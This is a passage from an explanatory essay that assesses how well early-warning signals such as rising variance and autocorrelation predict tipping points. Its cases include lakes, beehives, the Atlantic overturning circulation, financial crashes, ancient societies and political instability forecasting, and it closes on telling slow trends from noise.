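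Measurements across the surface of a lake have given mixed results too. *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation* (Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) found that spatial variance and spatial autocorrelation increased before a bloom, as predicted, with no discernible change in an unfertilised lake. In the later evaluation, both measures gave little or no warning.

### Records from nine lakes

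Most lake managers have weekly or monthly samples and no reference lake. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) tested the signals on such data in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, using long plankton records from nine lakes, including Windermere in England, Lake Kinneret in Israel and Lake Washington in the United States.

They first had to identify which records contained a *critical transition*, meaning an abrupt shift caused by crossing a fold. They looked for a sudden break over time, a matching break when they plotted plankton against temperature and nutrients, two separate clusters of values, and some overlap that would suggest hysteresis. They treated the phytoplankton (algae) and the zooplankton (the tiny animals that eat them) in each of the nine lakes separately, which made 18 cases. Only four cases met all the criteria, each in a different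 lake. Several others had abrupt breaks without the remaining evidence.

This gave them 44 series that were heading for a critical transition and 242 that were not. They measured how often each method put a series in the right group. They tested the usual moving window, an expanding window that keeps all the old data as it adds new readings, methods that combine several kinds of plankton, and EWSNet, a machine-learning model that estimates the probability of a transition.

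The best method combined data on several kinds of plankton in an expanding window. Its probability of giving a correct answer was 0.59 with monthly data (95% credible interval 0.38 to 0.77) and 0.71 with yearly data (0.47 to 0.87). Both intervals include 0.5, so the method may do no better than chance. The standard method, a moving window on a single series, had a probability of 0.29 with yearly data, which is probably worse than chance.

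EWSNet shows why a high detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. One version raised the alarm for nearly every monthly series, so it recognised 92% of those that were heading for a transition but only 20% of those that were not. After the researchers rescaled its training data, it raised very few alarms, and the figures were 12% and 77%.

These scores benefit from hindsight. O'Brien and colleagues tried different ways of removing trends and seasons and kept whichever worked best on the series that had transitions. That choice alone raised the probability of a correct prediction by 0.08 to 0.24, depending on the method. For comparison, the best method's probability of a correct prediction was 0.21 higher than a coin toss. A manager watching a lake in real time would not know in advance which way of removing trends and seasons would work best.

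Defenders of the signals can fairly object to parts of this test. O'Brien and colleagues call their classification a best guess. Hysteresis is visible only if the driver has at least partly weakened, so some of the shifts they rejected may have been critical transitions that nobody has yet tried to reverse. They also used individual plankton genera to represent a whole lake, although many genera may never show the slowing. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes think theory gives the strongest reason to expect the signals in shallow lakes, but the nine lakes include deep ones such as Lake Zurich, which researchers sample down to 135 metres.

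However, managers face the same difficulties, since they rarely know which kind of plankton would slow down or whether their lake has a fold. Spears (2017) argues that researchers often infer regime shifts in lakes by assuming one model of the change when several are possible, and that they may be wrong to trust that model. If most abrupt changes in lakes are not critical transitions, as O'Brien and colleagues found, a signal designed for critical transitions will miss many important changes even when it works perfectly.

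### Ten beehives

Honeybee colonies seem better suited to this kind of warning. They can collapse within one or two years when the mite *Varroa destructor* infests them, and a sensor in the hive can take thousands of readings in that time. Bees hold the temperature inside a healthy hive near 35°C in summer, so a weakening colony might correct small temperature changes more slowly.

Proverbio and colleagues used data from ten beehives in northern Italy in 2018. Five had heavy mite infestations and eventually collapsed, while beekeepers treated the other five, which survived. Sensors recorded the temperature every 20 minutes. The researchers calculated the early-warning statistics in an expanding window, using only the data available up to each date, and measured how steadily each statistic rose. Variance and autocorrelation rose in many hives, as the theory predicts, so someone studying only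 the infested hives could have concluded that the signals worked.

The researchers used a *receiver operating characteristic curve*, or ROC curve, to test whether the signals separated the two groups. As the rule for flagging hives goes from strict to lenient, the curve plots the share of collapsing hives it correctly flags against the share of surviving hives it wrongly flags. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen collapsing hive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. A perfect indicator has an area of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

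| Indicator | Area under the curve, daily averages | Area under the curve, 20-minute readings |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Mean temperature (falling) | 0.57 | 0.66 |

On daily data, variance rose more steadily in the hives that survived than in those that collapsed. This difference practically disappears with 20-minute readings, so falling variance is not a reliable warning either. Average temperature was the only indicator that beat guessing in both datasets, and even that is weak evidence. Each group has only five hives, so one unusual hive can change the area under the curve by as much as 0.2, which is more than the difference between 0.66 and the 0.5 expected from guessing.

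Proverbio and colleagues chose the mean-temperature threshold that best separated collapsing hives from surviving ones, and counted an alarm once a hive had stayed past it for five days. With 20-minute readings, all five collapsing hives and all five survivors set off the alarm. With daily averages, only three of the collapsing hives set it off, along with all five survivors.

The timing of the alarms helped only slightly to distinguish collapsing hives from survivors. Every hive's temperature pattern changed in autumn, usually around the middle of October. The alarm based on 20-minute data came 17 to 38 days before that change in four of the five collapsing hives, and 19 to 31 days before it in three of the five survivors. The study has no exact dates of collapse, so nobody can calculate true lead times. Proverbio and colleagues suggest that an imperfect alert a month early could still be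 useful to a beekeeper. That seems right if the response is to open the hive and count mites, which wastes little effort when the alarm is false.

The researchers also simulated a colony in which foraging bees died at a slowly rising rate. With one year of data, they found no lasting significant signal at any sampling frequency. With 10,000 days of data, signals became significant after about 1,600 days, or more than four years, as long as readings were less than 100 days apart. An infested colony would die long before then, and more frequent readings didn't shorten the wait enough to be useful.

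In these simulations, the healthy colony shrinks smoothly to nothing as the death rate rises, with no final jump. The mean may have done best because it shows this decline directly. Temperature is also only a loose proxy for the number of bees, and in several hives it stayed steady from August to October while that number fell. The fluctuations were strongly autocorrelated from the start, which left less room for autocorrelation to rise.

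Ten hives are too few to show how well the signals work for bees in general. But the conditions were favourable, with frequent readings and a known cause of collapse, and variance and autocorrelation still did not help identify which colonies would die.

### The Atlantic overturning circulation

The best-known climate case is the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm, salty surface water north and returns cold water south at depth. The circulation partly sustains itself, because the salt it carries north helps make the water there dense enough to sink, and the sinking helps keep the current going. Meltwater and rain dilute the salt, which can weaken the current. A weaker current brings less salt north, which could weaken it further.

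Instruments spanning the Atlantic have measured its overturning circulation continuously only since 2004. For a longer record, researchers rely on indirect indices, such as sea-surface temperatures south of Greenland. In *Observation-based early-warning signals for a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, Boers (2021) examined eight indices based on temperature and salinity and found significant signs of declining stability in all of them. He concluded that the circulation might be close to a critical transition.

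Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, went further and estimated when the collapse would happen. They assumed that the circulation follows the fold equation and that the driver has moved towards the threshold at a steady rate since the 1920s. They used the variance and autocorrelation of sea-surface temperatures since 1870 to estimate the remaining distance to the threshold, then extrapolated the trend to zero. Their central estimate was 2057, with a 95% interval from 2025 to 2095.

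A hypothetical example shows how much such a date depends on the estimate of the present distance. Suppose the distance was 1 in 1924 and shrank linearly to 0.3 in 2020. At that rate, it would reach zero in about 2061. If the distance in 2020 was really 0.5, the date would be 2116, and if it was 0.2, the date would be 2044. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's interval covers the statistical error within their model, but not the possibility that the model is wrong or that the temperatures are a poor measure of the circulation.

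Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*. Boers is a co-author, so the criticism doesn't come from people who reject the signals altogether. Ben-Yami and colleagues argue that nobody can verify the assumptions behind the extrapolation, that a single index may not represent the circulation, and that the temperature records have changed as coverage improved and researchers filled gaps. When they applied the same kind of estimate to different indices and datasets, the tipping dates ranged from 2050 to 8065.

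Improved instruments can create a false sign of critical slowing down. Suppose that the true fluctuations have a constant variance of 1 and a constant lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.8. Early measurements add random errors with a variance of 1, which lowers the observed autocorrelation to 0.8/2, or 0.40. Better instruments later cut the error variance to 0.25, and the observed autocorrelation rises to 0.8/1.25, or 0.64. Dakos and colleagues describe the same effect in satellite records and suggest a check. Better measurement makes the observed variance fall, here from 2 to 1.25, whereas slowing recovery should make it rise. The check is useful, but filling gaps in old records can distort both statistics in other ways.

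Errors can also make the threshold seem further away than it is, as Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen showed in 2026 for unrelated fluctuations in an index. So the objections to the 2057 date widen the range of possible dates in both directions, rather than making a later collapse more likely.

Simulations haven't settled whether the Atlantic overturning circulation is likely to collapse. Baker, Bell and colleagues ran 34 climate models with extreme greenhouse-gas levels or large additions of fresh water (*Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, 2025). In all of them, winds over the Southern Ocean kept a weakened circulation going. Drijfhout, Angevaare and colleagues examined simulations that continue past 2100 and found that the deep northern part of the circulation shut down in every one with high emissions (*Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100*,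 2025). The disagreement is partly about how weak the circulation must be to count as collapsed.

Warning statistics can't distinguish between these outcomes, because they would respond to a loss of stability in either. Dakos and colleagues also point out that the circulation would take decades to tip, so it might be difficult to tell from the signals that it had already passed the threshold. The eight indices are a reason for concern about the circulation's stability, but they don't support a prediction of when it would tip. If they had shown no warning signs, that would not have been a strong reason for reassurance.

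### A tally of 229 papers

The signals look much less reliable in these individual cases than in the published literature as a whole. In a 2024 review, Dakos and colleagues found 229 papers that applied a warning signal to real data. About 44% were in ecology, 23% in health and 15% in climate science, with the rest in the social and physical sciences. Results were positive in 67.8% of the papers and negative in only 3.4%, or about eight papers. Roughly a quarter had mixed results, and about 5% were inconclusive.

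"Positive" here means that the paper reported finding a warning, not that anyone predicted the tipping point. Most of the studies looked back at tipping points that researchers already knew about, so even honest researchers could easily settle on an analysis that shows a rise in the signal beforehand.

Dakos and colleagues give further reasons to doubt their total. Many of the successes come from simple systems or controlled laboratory experiments, which show that the effect exists but provide little evidence about forests or fisheries. Authors are more likely to submit significant results, and journals to publish them. The papers also use different statistical tests and significance levels, and Dakos and colleagues could not determine how often researchers had tried several and kept the best.

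The results for individual indicators show a similar pattern. Of the 65 indicators in the review, 44 appeared in only one paper. The rarely used ones tended to have positive results, while the most common, such as variance and autocorrelation, had every kind of result. Dakos and colleagues think indicators designed for one system may be better, which could explain part of the difference. But an indicator invented for one dataset and tested only once, on that same dataset, has had little opportunity to fail.

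None of this means the true success rate is near zero. The Peter Lake experiments did find signals, and they don't depend on hindsight in the same way. Dakos and colleagues also defend a more modest use of the signals, comparing similar ecosystems to find which recover most slowly. A forest agency with a hundred similar forests could use such a ranking to decide where to look first, without claiming that any forest is about to collapse. Wilkinson and colleagues found that the indicators correctly ranked their lakes by resilience.

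### The prosecutor's fallacy

One of the biases in that tally can produce apparent warnings even where no system was losing stability. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) describe it in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*. A prosecutor commits this fallacy by confusing the probability that an innocent person would match the evidence with the probability that a person who matches is innocent. For example, a blood sample from a crime scene might match only 1 person in 10,000, and the prosecutor might tell the jury that the defendant, who matches, therefore has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being innocent. But in a city of a million people about 100 would match, and without other evidence the defendant is just one of them.

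Readers of research on warning signals can easily confuse how often a signal comes before a collapse with how often a collapse follows a signal. Imagine 1,000 identical lakes in which the driver stays constant and recovery never slows. Over a few decades, runs of bad storms push 20 of them into the turbid state by chance. The variance rises beforehand in 12 of these 20 lakes, and it also rises in 98 of the 980 that stay clear. A researcher who collects records only from lakes that shifted will report that the signal preceded 60% of shifts. A manager watching all 1,000 lakes would get 110 alarms, and a shift would follow only 12 of them, or about 11%.

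Even those 12 were not warnings in the intended sense, because none of the lakes was approaching a threshold. The variance rose more often in the lakes that shifted because a system that tips by chance usually has to move to the edge of its stable range first, and that movement raises the variance of the last readings before it tips.

A window of 50 readings might have a variance of 1 and a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.4. If the last five readings climb towards the edge, at 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 standard deviations from the mean, the variance rises to about 1.3 and the autocorrelation to about 0.5. Both indicators have then increased just before the transition, although the recovery rate has not changed. Similar excursions happened in the lakes that stayed clear, but most turned back sooner, and those records were not selected to end in the middle of one.

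Boettiger and Hastings showed the effect by simulating systems that could tip purely by chance and analysing only those that did. The usual statistics produced more false positives than they should have. A method that fitted explicit models to the data and compared them was less prone to this error but still made it.

The bias affects any study that chooses its cases by their outcome. Gsell (2016), for instance, assessed four common indicators on long records from five freshwater ecosystems, all of which had gone through sudden and lasting transitions. This design can show how often the indicators miss a transition, but not how often they raise false alarms, because it includes no undisturbed ecosystems. Research on past climate shifts has the same limitation, because researchers chose those stretches of the record for the shifts in them.

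The remedy is to include systems that did not change, chosen by the same criteria as those that did. The Peter Lake experiment used a neighbouring lake for comparison, O'Brien and colleagues included 242 series without a critical transition, and the bee study included five surviving hives. The signals did much worse in the last two studies than in the published tally. Selection probably explains a good part of the gap, though sparse data and badly chosen variables must contribute too. This remedy isn't available for the Atlantic circulation, because the only others to compare it with are simulated.

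## How well do warnings work in human societies?

About 12% of the 229 papers that Dakos and colleagues reviewed were on societies, and none of those reported a negative result. Hindsight and selective publication can easily produce such a record, so the individual studies are a better guide to how well warnings work.

### Stock-market crashes

Finance has the best data because exchanges have recorded prices every trading day for more than a century and crashes have known dates. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, tested the signals on three American stock indices (the Dow Jones, the S&P 500 and the NASDAQ) and on the main German and British ones. They used about 1,000 trading days before each crash, ending at the index's peak. After removing the trend, they calculated variance and lag-1 autocorrelation in 500-day windows.

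Before the Dow's crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, variance rose strongly every time, but autocorrelation rose weakly or not at all. The other markets behaved much the same way, though the statistical support was weaker in some cases. Rising variance without rising autocorrelation points to bigger shocks rather than slower recovery, so Guttal and colleagues conclude that the crashes did not come from an approach to a tipping point. They got the same pattern from a model with two stable states by increasing the shocks while holding the driver constant. They can't say whether the real shocks came from outside the market or from traders reacting to one another.

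Rising variance could still be a useful warning, whatever its cause. In 115 years of Dow data, Guttal and colleagues found 16 periods in which variance rose very steadily. They count nine of these as warnings and seven as false alarms, and report that no major crash came without a warning. The count of nine is generous. One of those periods ended in May 1927, more than two years before the crash of October 1929. Another began in December 1995, and anyone who sold shares then would have missed four years of rising prices before the crash of 2000. They count a third as a warning of a crisis in Israel in 1983. They also noted that variability was rising in the NASDAQ and the German index in September 2015, and suggested that a crisis might be coming if the rise continued. Neither market had a crash on the scale of 2008 in the next four years.

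Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018) ran a similar test in *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?* and got different results. They used shorter records, of 200 and 500 trading days, with windows half the length of each record. The table gives Kendall's tau for the 200-day records. The TED spread is the interest rate on loans between banks minus the rate on short-term US government debt, and the VIX measures how much traders expect the S&P 500 to move.

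| Crisis | Series | Trend in autocorrelation | Trend in standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Monday, 1987 | S&P 500 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Asian crisis, 1997 | Hang Seng (Hong Kong) | −0.29 | 0.78 |
| Dot-com crash, 2000 | NASDAQ | −0.67 | 0.50 |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | S&P 500 | −0.64 | −0.76 |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | TED spread | 0.49 | −0.86 |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | VIX | −0.60 | −0.74 |

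Only Black Monday has the expected rise in both. Diks and colleagues found statistical evidence of slowing before 1987, but mixed or insignificant evidence for the later crises.

Guttal and colleagues found no slowing in the S&P 500 before the 1987 crash, which disagrees with the result from Diks and colleagues. This may be partly because their records end on different dates. Guttal and colleagues stopped at the peak, which for the Dow was 25 August. Diks and colleagues continued to 13 October, six days before the crash, so about a third of their last 100-day window comes after the Dow's peak. A smoothed trend fits poorly around a turning point, and the leftover error looks like autocorrelation.

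Variability in 2008 also rose in one study and fell in the other. The longer record includes the calm years before the crisis, while the 200-day record begins in late 2007, when mortgage lenders were already failing. A regulator in the summer of 2008 could honestly have reported either result.

### Neolithic farmers and Pueblo villages

Archaeologists can look at much longer periods, but they have to reconstruct the time series first. In *European Neolithic societies showed early warning signals of population collapse*, Downey, Haas and Shennan (2016) used radiocarbon dates as a stand-in for population, on the assumption that more people leave more charcoal, bone and other datable remains. Each date is a range of possible years, so they added up the probabilities to get a curve for each region between about 8,000 and 4,000 years ago. In seven of nine regions, both autocorrelation and variance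 rose before the population collapsed.

Dating error could raise autocorrelation by itself, because it spreads each event over many years and makes neighbouring values alike. If the true yearly values are independent and dating error acts like a five-year moving average, the lag-1 autocorrelation is 0.8, even though no year affects the next. If the dates become less precise and the average covers ten years, it rises to 0.9. However, this would also halve the variance, and Downey and colleagues found that variance rose. They also simulated errors in calibration, uneven sampling and the loss of older remains, and concluded that these were unlikely to explain the result. This seems a fair answer to the simplest version of the objection, but it can't rule out every combination of errors, especially as a growing population leaves more dates, which can raise the variance by itself.

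The American Southwest has much better dates, because tree rings in building timbers can show the year a tree was cut. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, used such dates to build a yearly record of construction. They found signs of critical slowing down before repeated transformations of Pueblo society, which is consistent with archaeological evidence that violence grew as the transformations approached. Drought probably contributed, but on this account it struck societies that were already fragile. Variance in settlement size may also be a warning sign. Global Tipping Points cites work by Spielmann and others in which it indicated coming collapse.

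All nine Neolithic regions had a collapse, and the Pueblo study also worked back from known transformations, so both have the selection problem that Boettiger and Hastings identified. Precise dates don't solve this problem, and it is hard to fix because archaeologists divide the past into periods at the points where something changed. Building is also only a proxy, since a run of years with little construction might mean that a community was struggling to recover from a bad harvest or that it already had enough houses.

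### Adverts for electric cars

Slower recovery from a shock can be a sign of welcome change. If an old technology is losing its hold on a market, the effects of a shock that draws attention to the new one should take longer to fade. Global Tipping Points' *Predicting tipping points* (2023) suggests looking for this by timing the recovery from a known event and by tracking autocorrelation over several years.

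Boulton, Buxton and Lenton (2025), in *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point*, tried both on the British car market. They used the daily share of advert views on Auto Trader, the country's largest car-selling website, that went to electric cars from 2018 to July 2023. Most of the cars were second-hand. The share jumped five times, after two government announcements about banning new petrol cars, a fuel shortage in 2021 and two rises in fuel prices in 2022. The time it took to fall three-quarters of the way back grew more than sixfold between the second jump and the fifth. Autocorrelation and variance in two-year windows also rose, with taus of 0.76 and 0.89.

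The five jumps had different causes, though. The first two followed announcements, which are news for a few days, while the last two followed high fuel prices, which can persist for weeks. Attention may have faded slowly after the last two because petrol was still expensive. Boulton and colleagues argue that they control for such differences by measuring each recovery relative to its own spike, but this adjusts only for the size of the shock and not for how long it lasted.

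The variance may also have risen simply because electric cars' share of enquiries on the site grew, from 0.9% in 2019 to 7% in 2023. If daily swings grow with the share, the variance rises without any change in recovery.

The significance test compared the trends with those in randomly reordered data. Reordering removes the data's memory, meaning the dependence of each value on earlier ones, so data that are merely slow to change could appear to show a warning signal. The referee Lennart Baumgärtner made much the same objection in the published review of Boulton and colleagues' paper. They replied that the reordering was designed to destroy the memory, which describes the test but doesn't answer his objection. When they split the data by price, most of the trends were not significant.

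Views of electric cars priced between £10,000 and £20,000 rose sharply from December 2022, and Boulton and colleagues think this part of the market may have passed a tipping point. They also mention a more ordinary explanation, which is that many cars came off three-year leases from March 2023 and second-hand prices fell. However, the upturn began about three months before that. The electric share of new cars rose from 16.5% in 2023 to a little over 18% in 2024, which is not runaway growth. Another referee, Gianluca Grimalda, wrote that it would take "a big leap of faith" to expect a switch on the strength of a few episodes of slowing. The series is good for studying how attention recovers, but it doesn't yet show that the signal predicts anything.

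### Students who stopped practising

In a much larger study, *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out*, Saqr, López-Pernas and colleagues (2026) claim the first evidence of critical slowing down in education. They analysed 1.67 million attempts at maths problems by 9,401 pupils on a German and Dutch learning platform. They scored each attempt relative to the average for that problem and followed six indicators, starting from a window of 50 problems. They counted a warning when an indicator moved more than two standard deviations from its own earlier average at least twice in a row. By this rule, 88.2% of the pupils showed a warning before they stopped.

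All 9,401 pupils in the study had dropped out before finishing their practice. Because the study did not compare them with pupils who stayed, it gives a detection rate of 88.2% but no false-alarm rate. The platform has about 300,000 users a year, so the same analysis was presumably possible for pupils who finished.

The figure is also high because a warning from any one of the six indicators was enough. Autocorrelation, the most direct measure of slowing, gave a warning in only 51.7% of pupils. "Return rate" gave one in the same 51.7%, because the study defines it as 1 minus autocorrelation, so there are at most five separate indicators. If five independent indicators each gave a warning by chance in 35% of pupils, at least one would do so in 88%. Real indicators overlap, and the chance rate here is unknown, but the example shows that the headline figure means little without a comparison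 group.

Saqr and colleagues point out that 77.7% of the warnings came in the second half of each pupil's record, and treat this as a signature of critical slowing down. But the method needs 50 problems before it can give any warning, and the average pupil solved 178, so no warnings were possible in the first 28% of an average record. If warnings were spread evenly over the rest, about 70% would fall in the second half, which is close to the reported figure. The last quarter also had slightly fewer warnings than the third quarter.

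About 14.5% of pupils showed warnings only in the first half of their records. Saqr and colleagues argue that many of these were not false alarms, because the pupils' scores changed substantially afterwards. In 58.9% of the cases the scores went up, and fewer than a third of the changes were statistically significant. Saqr and colleagues measure change as a percentage of the earlier score, which is often close to zero because scores are relative to the average. A rise from 0.01 to 0.03 therefore counts as a large change, an improvement of 200%. A teacher can't do much with a warning if it can precede dropping out, improvement or no clear change.

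### People react, and they hide what they think

Some of these problems would go away with better study design. Others come from differences between people and plankton.

Unlike lakes, people can react to forecasts about them. Global Tipping Points notes that traders are themselves trying to predict the market and acting on their predictions. If investors believed that rising variance meant a crash, they would sell when it rose, which could bring the crash forward or deflate the market early. Saqr and colleagues raise the same problem for schools, where pupils might behave differently once they or their teachers could see the warnings. A correct warning can also look like a false alarm in the record if it leads a government to prevent the crisis.

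Expectations can change a society very quickly. Grimalda gives the example of every government banning fossil fuels from tomorrow. The theory of critical slowing down would not apply to such a sudden change, because it requires the driver to change gradually. People also anticipate ordinary events together. Global Tipping Points' *Early warning signals in social-ecological systems* (2023) describes how autocorrelation in social media posts can rise just because a holiday is approaching.

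Policy changes the system being monitored. After the crash of 1987, American exchanges introduced rules that halt trading when prices fall too far, so the market recovered from shocks under different rules in 2008 than in 1987. Such changes matter more when data are sparse, because the record then has to cover more years. If a window needs about 50 readings and covers half the record, a yearly series has to run for a century, and few countries keep the same constitution, borders and economy for that long. Surveys and interviews are expensive, so researchers often do them only once or at irregular intervals. Global Tipping Points adds that even two communities in one country can differ in who holds power, who has information and how well people can adapt, so a threshold found in one may not apply in the other.

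People can also conceal what an observer needs to measure. In *Now Out of Never*, Timur Kuran (1991) asked why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. He cites a survey taken after the Berlin Wall fell in which 76% of East Germans said that the revolution had taken them completely by surprise. He argues that people who privately oppose a regime pretend to support it while open opposition is dangerous. Each person has a threshold, the share of the population that must already be protesting before he or she will join.

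Kuran illustrates this with ten people whose thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. The first person protests whatever the others do, which makes 10%. Nobody else has a threshold that low, so the protest stays at one person. If a bad experience with an official lowers the second person's threshold from 20 to 10, that person joins and the protest reaches 20%. That brings in the third person, which brings in the fourth, until nine of the ten are protesting. If the third person's threshold had been 30, the protest would have stopped at two people. Before the second person's threshold changes, the two societies look identical from outside, because each has one protester.

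A large population with smoothly spread thresholds could show some slowing, with small protests drawing in more people and lasting longer as the tipping point approached. But detecting this would require frequent, honest records of small protests, and a dictatorship suppresses both the protests and the records. Kuran's account is also hard to test for lack of data, because nobody had measured the thresholds beforehand. It does explain how a regime can look stable to its own police shortly before it falls, and it implies that calm public behaviour is poor evidence of stability wherever speaking out is risky.

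### When the human series gives the better signal

Social data look more promising in models that combine people with an ecosystem. In a typical model, people harvest a forest or fishery, and their willingness to conserve it depends on its condition, the cost and what others do. Global Tipping Points' chapter on social-ecological models reports that adding people produced a larger number of stable states, and so more tipping points, in every comparison it reviewed. It also weakened the usual warning signals in the ecosystem. In three modelling studies that compared social and ecological time series, only the social series gave a reliable warning. Depending on the model, that series tracked the share of people who favoured conservation, the average profit of harvesters, or the catch for a given amount of effort.

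One plausible reason is that people's reactions steady the ecosystem. If support for conservation grows whenever the forest shrinks, the forest stays fairly constant while opinion shifts. An ecologist who counts only trees would then miss most of the change.

Profits and catches are also easier to collect than fish counts, and often somebody records them already. A modeller knows exactly what every simulated person thinks, but people in a real survey give only the answers they are willing to give. Where Kuran's argument applies, opinion could be the worst series to rely on. Profits and catches are probably safer because they reflect what people do.

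### Learning from past crises

Political forecasters mostly instead compare many past cases in which countries fell into crisis with cases in which they didn't, and look for conditions that separate the two groups. This method doesn't require a theory of slowing down, and the stable countries provide a comparison that most studies of warning signals lack.

The best-known example comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a group of researchers funded by the US government. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) covers instability from 1955 to 2003, including civil wars and reversals of democracy. Its model used four measures: the type of regime, infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring countries and official discrimination against minorities. The model was over 80% accurate at distinguishing, two years ahead, countries that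 became unstable from those that stayed stable. The type of regime mattered most, and partial democracies with bitter factional divisions were at particularly high risk.

The accuracy figure comes from a sample in which each crisis had three stable cases for comparison. Suppose a model is right about 80% of the cases in both groups. In a sample of 25 crises and 75 stable cases, it would flag 20 crises and 15 stable countries, so most of its alarms would be correct. Real crises are much rarer. In a world of 160 countries where three become unstable in a year, the same model would flag two or three of them along with about 31 stable countries, and only one alarm in 14 would be right. Such alarms can still help a foreign ministry decide which countries to study more closely, but they can't justify drastic action against any one of them.

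The model's accuracy has also varied a good deal over time. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2020) found that it peaked from 1995 to 2004, the decade that Goldstone and colleagues had used for their own test, and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings explain only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time.

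Newer systems use more data and forecast more often. *ViEWS: A political violence early-warning system* (Hegre, Allansson and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that publishes monthly forecasts of political violence up to three years ahead, for countries and for squares of land about 55 kilometres across. Overall accuracy can be misleading for such systems, because conflicts tend to persist. If 30 of 160 countries are at war this month, and next month one war ends and one begins elsewhere, a forecast of "no change" is right for 158 countries, or nearly 99%, but misses the only new war. Outbreaks in previously peaceful countries are the most valuable to predict and the rarest in the data, which Mueller and Rauh (2022) describe as the hard problem in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*. They try to improve the forecasts with topics drawn from more than four million newspaper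 articles.

Similar methods can forecast the loss of democracy. Morgan, Beger and Glynn (2019), in *Varieties of Forecasts*, estimated the risk that a country would drop to a lower category within two years, for example from liberal to merely electoral democracy. This turns a gradual process into an event that a model can be trained to predict. But a country can weaken its courts and press for years without dropping a category, and the forecasts do not cover damage that stops just short of a drop.

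Peaceful mass uprisings seem especially hard to predict. Chenoweth and Ulfelder (2017), in *Can Structural Conditions Explain the Onset of Nonviolent Uprisings?*, compared models based on grievances, modernisation, resources and political opportunity. All the models had mixed results when the researchers used them to forecast the uprisings of 2011 and 2012 from earlier data. This is roughly what we would expect from Kuran's argument.

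### Turchin's forecast for 2020

Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, used a method somewhere between the two. In a 2010 letter to *Nature*, he warned that political instability in the United States and western Europe was likely to grow over the next decade and peak around 2020. He based this on pressures that build up slowly. His Political Stress Indicator multiplies three measures: how ready ordinary people are to mobilise (for instance, because wages are falling behind), how fiercely elites compete for a limited number of positions, and how weak the state's finances are. If each measure rises by half, the indicator more than triples.

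Using the indicator is more like measuring the phosphorus in a lake than measuring how quickly the water clears. It tracks the driver of unrest, so it can work even if nothing slows down, and it may give warning decades ahead. But it can't be used to predict what will set off the unrest, or exactly when.

In *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, Turchin and Korotayev (2020) checked the 2010 forecast and found that anti-government demonstrations and riots had risen dramatically in the United States, Britain and several other western European countries. Few forecasts of social change are on record ten years in advance, and this one deserves credit for avoiding hindsight.

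The forecast is still a single success. Unrest must either rise or fall from one decade to the next, so a forecaster with no knowledge would be right about half the time. The date around 2020 is more impressive, but it rested partly on a supposed fifty-year cycle in American violence. That cycle was based on peaks around 1870, 1920 and 1970, which are too few to establish one. The pandemic and the police killing of George Floyd also contributed to the unrest of 2020, and the indicator predicted neither. Turchin can reply that such triggers matter only when the pressure is already high. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since a quiet decade could mean that no trigger occurred. Laura Spinney's *Human cycles* (2012), an article in *Nature*, reports a more basic objection, which is that many historians doubt that societies follow general laws at all.

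### Why the number of past cases matters

The forecast of unrest and the instability models both depend on a set of past events similar enough to the next one. The number of these events limits how precisely anyone can estimate the error rate. If a rule caught 80 of 100 past crises, its detection rate is 80%, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If it caught 4 of 5, the rate is the same, but the standard error is about 18 points. Choosing the rule using those same five cases makes the estimate even less reliable, because with enough candidate measures, some combination will fit five cases by chance.

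The events also have to be comparable. Bowlsby and colleagues' results suggest that even civil wars and coups, of which there have been many, change enough over a few decades that a good model stops predicting them well. When no society has yet completed a kind of change, forecasters have no positive cases. They usually rely on an analogy instead, such as using states that live on oil revenue to predict what happens when governments stop needing their citizens' taxes. Even if such a model fit every oil state perfectly, its error rate for the new case would depend on how good the analogy was, and forecasters cannot judge that from the data on oil states.

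## How long does it take to tell a slow trend from noise?

A slow drift can happen without any change in recovery from disturbances and without past cases to learn from, but the decline still shows in the data and becomes obvious if people wait long enough. The wait needed depends on how large the ordinary fluctuations are and how long each one lasts.

### Noise that looks like a trend

Five low years at the end of a record can look like the start of a decline even without a trend. Suppose a hypothetical index is measured once a year and fluctuates randomly around a fixed average. If each year's fluctuation is independent of the last, the chance that five given years all fall below average is 1 in 32. If the fluctuations have a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.5, the chance is roughly 1 in 10, because a low year tends to be followed by another. Constant autocorrelation is enough to cause this problem,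 which is separate from the use of rising autocorrelation as a warning sign.

When readings are positively autocorrelated, a record is equivalent to a smaller number of independent readings. *The significance of trends in long-term correlated records* (2014) gives a formula in which $L$ readings with autocorrelation $a$ count as about $L(1-a)/(1+a)$ independent ones. Sixty yearly readings therefore count as about 20 if the autocorrelation is 0.5, and fewer than 7 if it is 0.8.

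The extreme case is a *random walk*, in which no shock ever fades:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + e_t$$

In an index that follows a random walk, each year's value is last year's value plus a random step, equally likely to be up or down. If the steps have a standard deviation of 2 points, about one such index in six will be at least 10 points below its starting level after 25 years. About one in five will be below its starting level for at least nine-tenths of a long record. Either could look like decades of decline, even though the steps have no downward bias.

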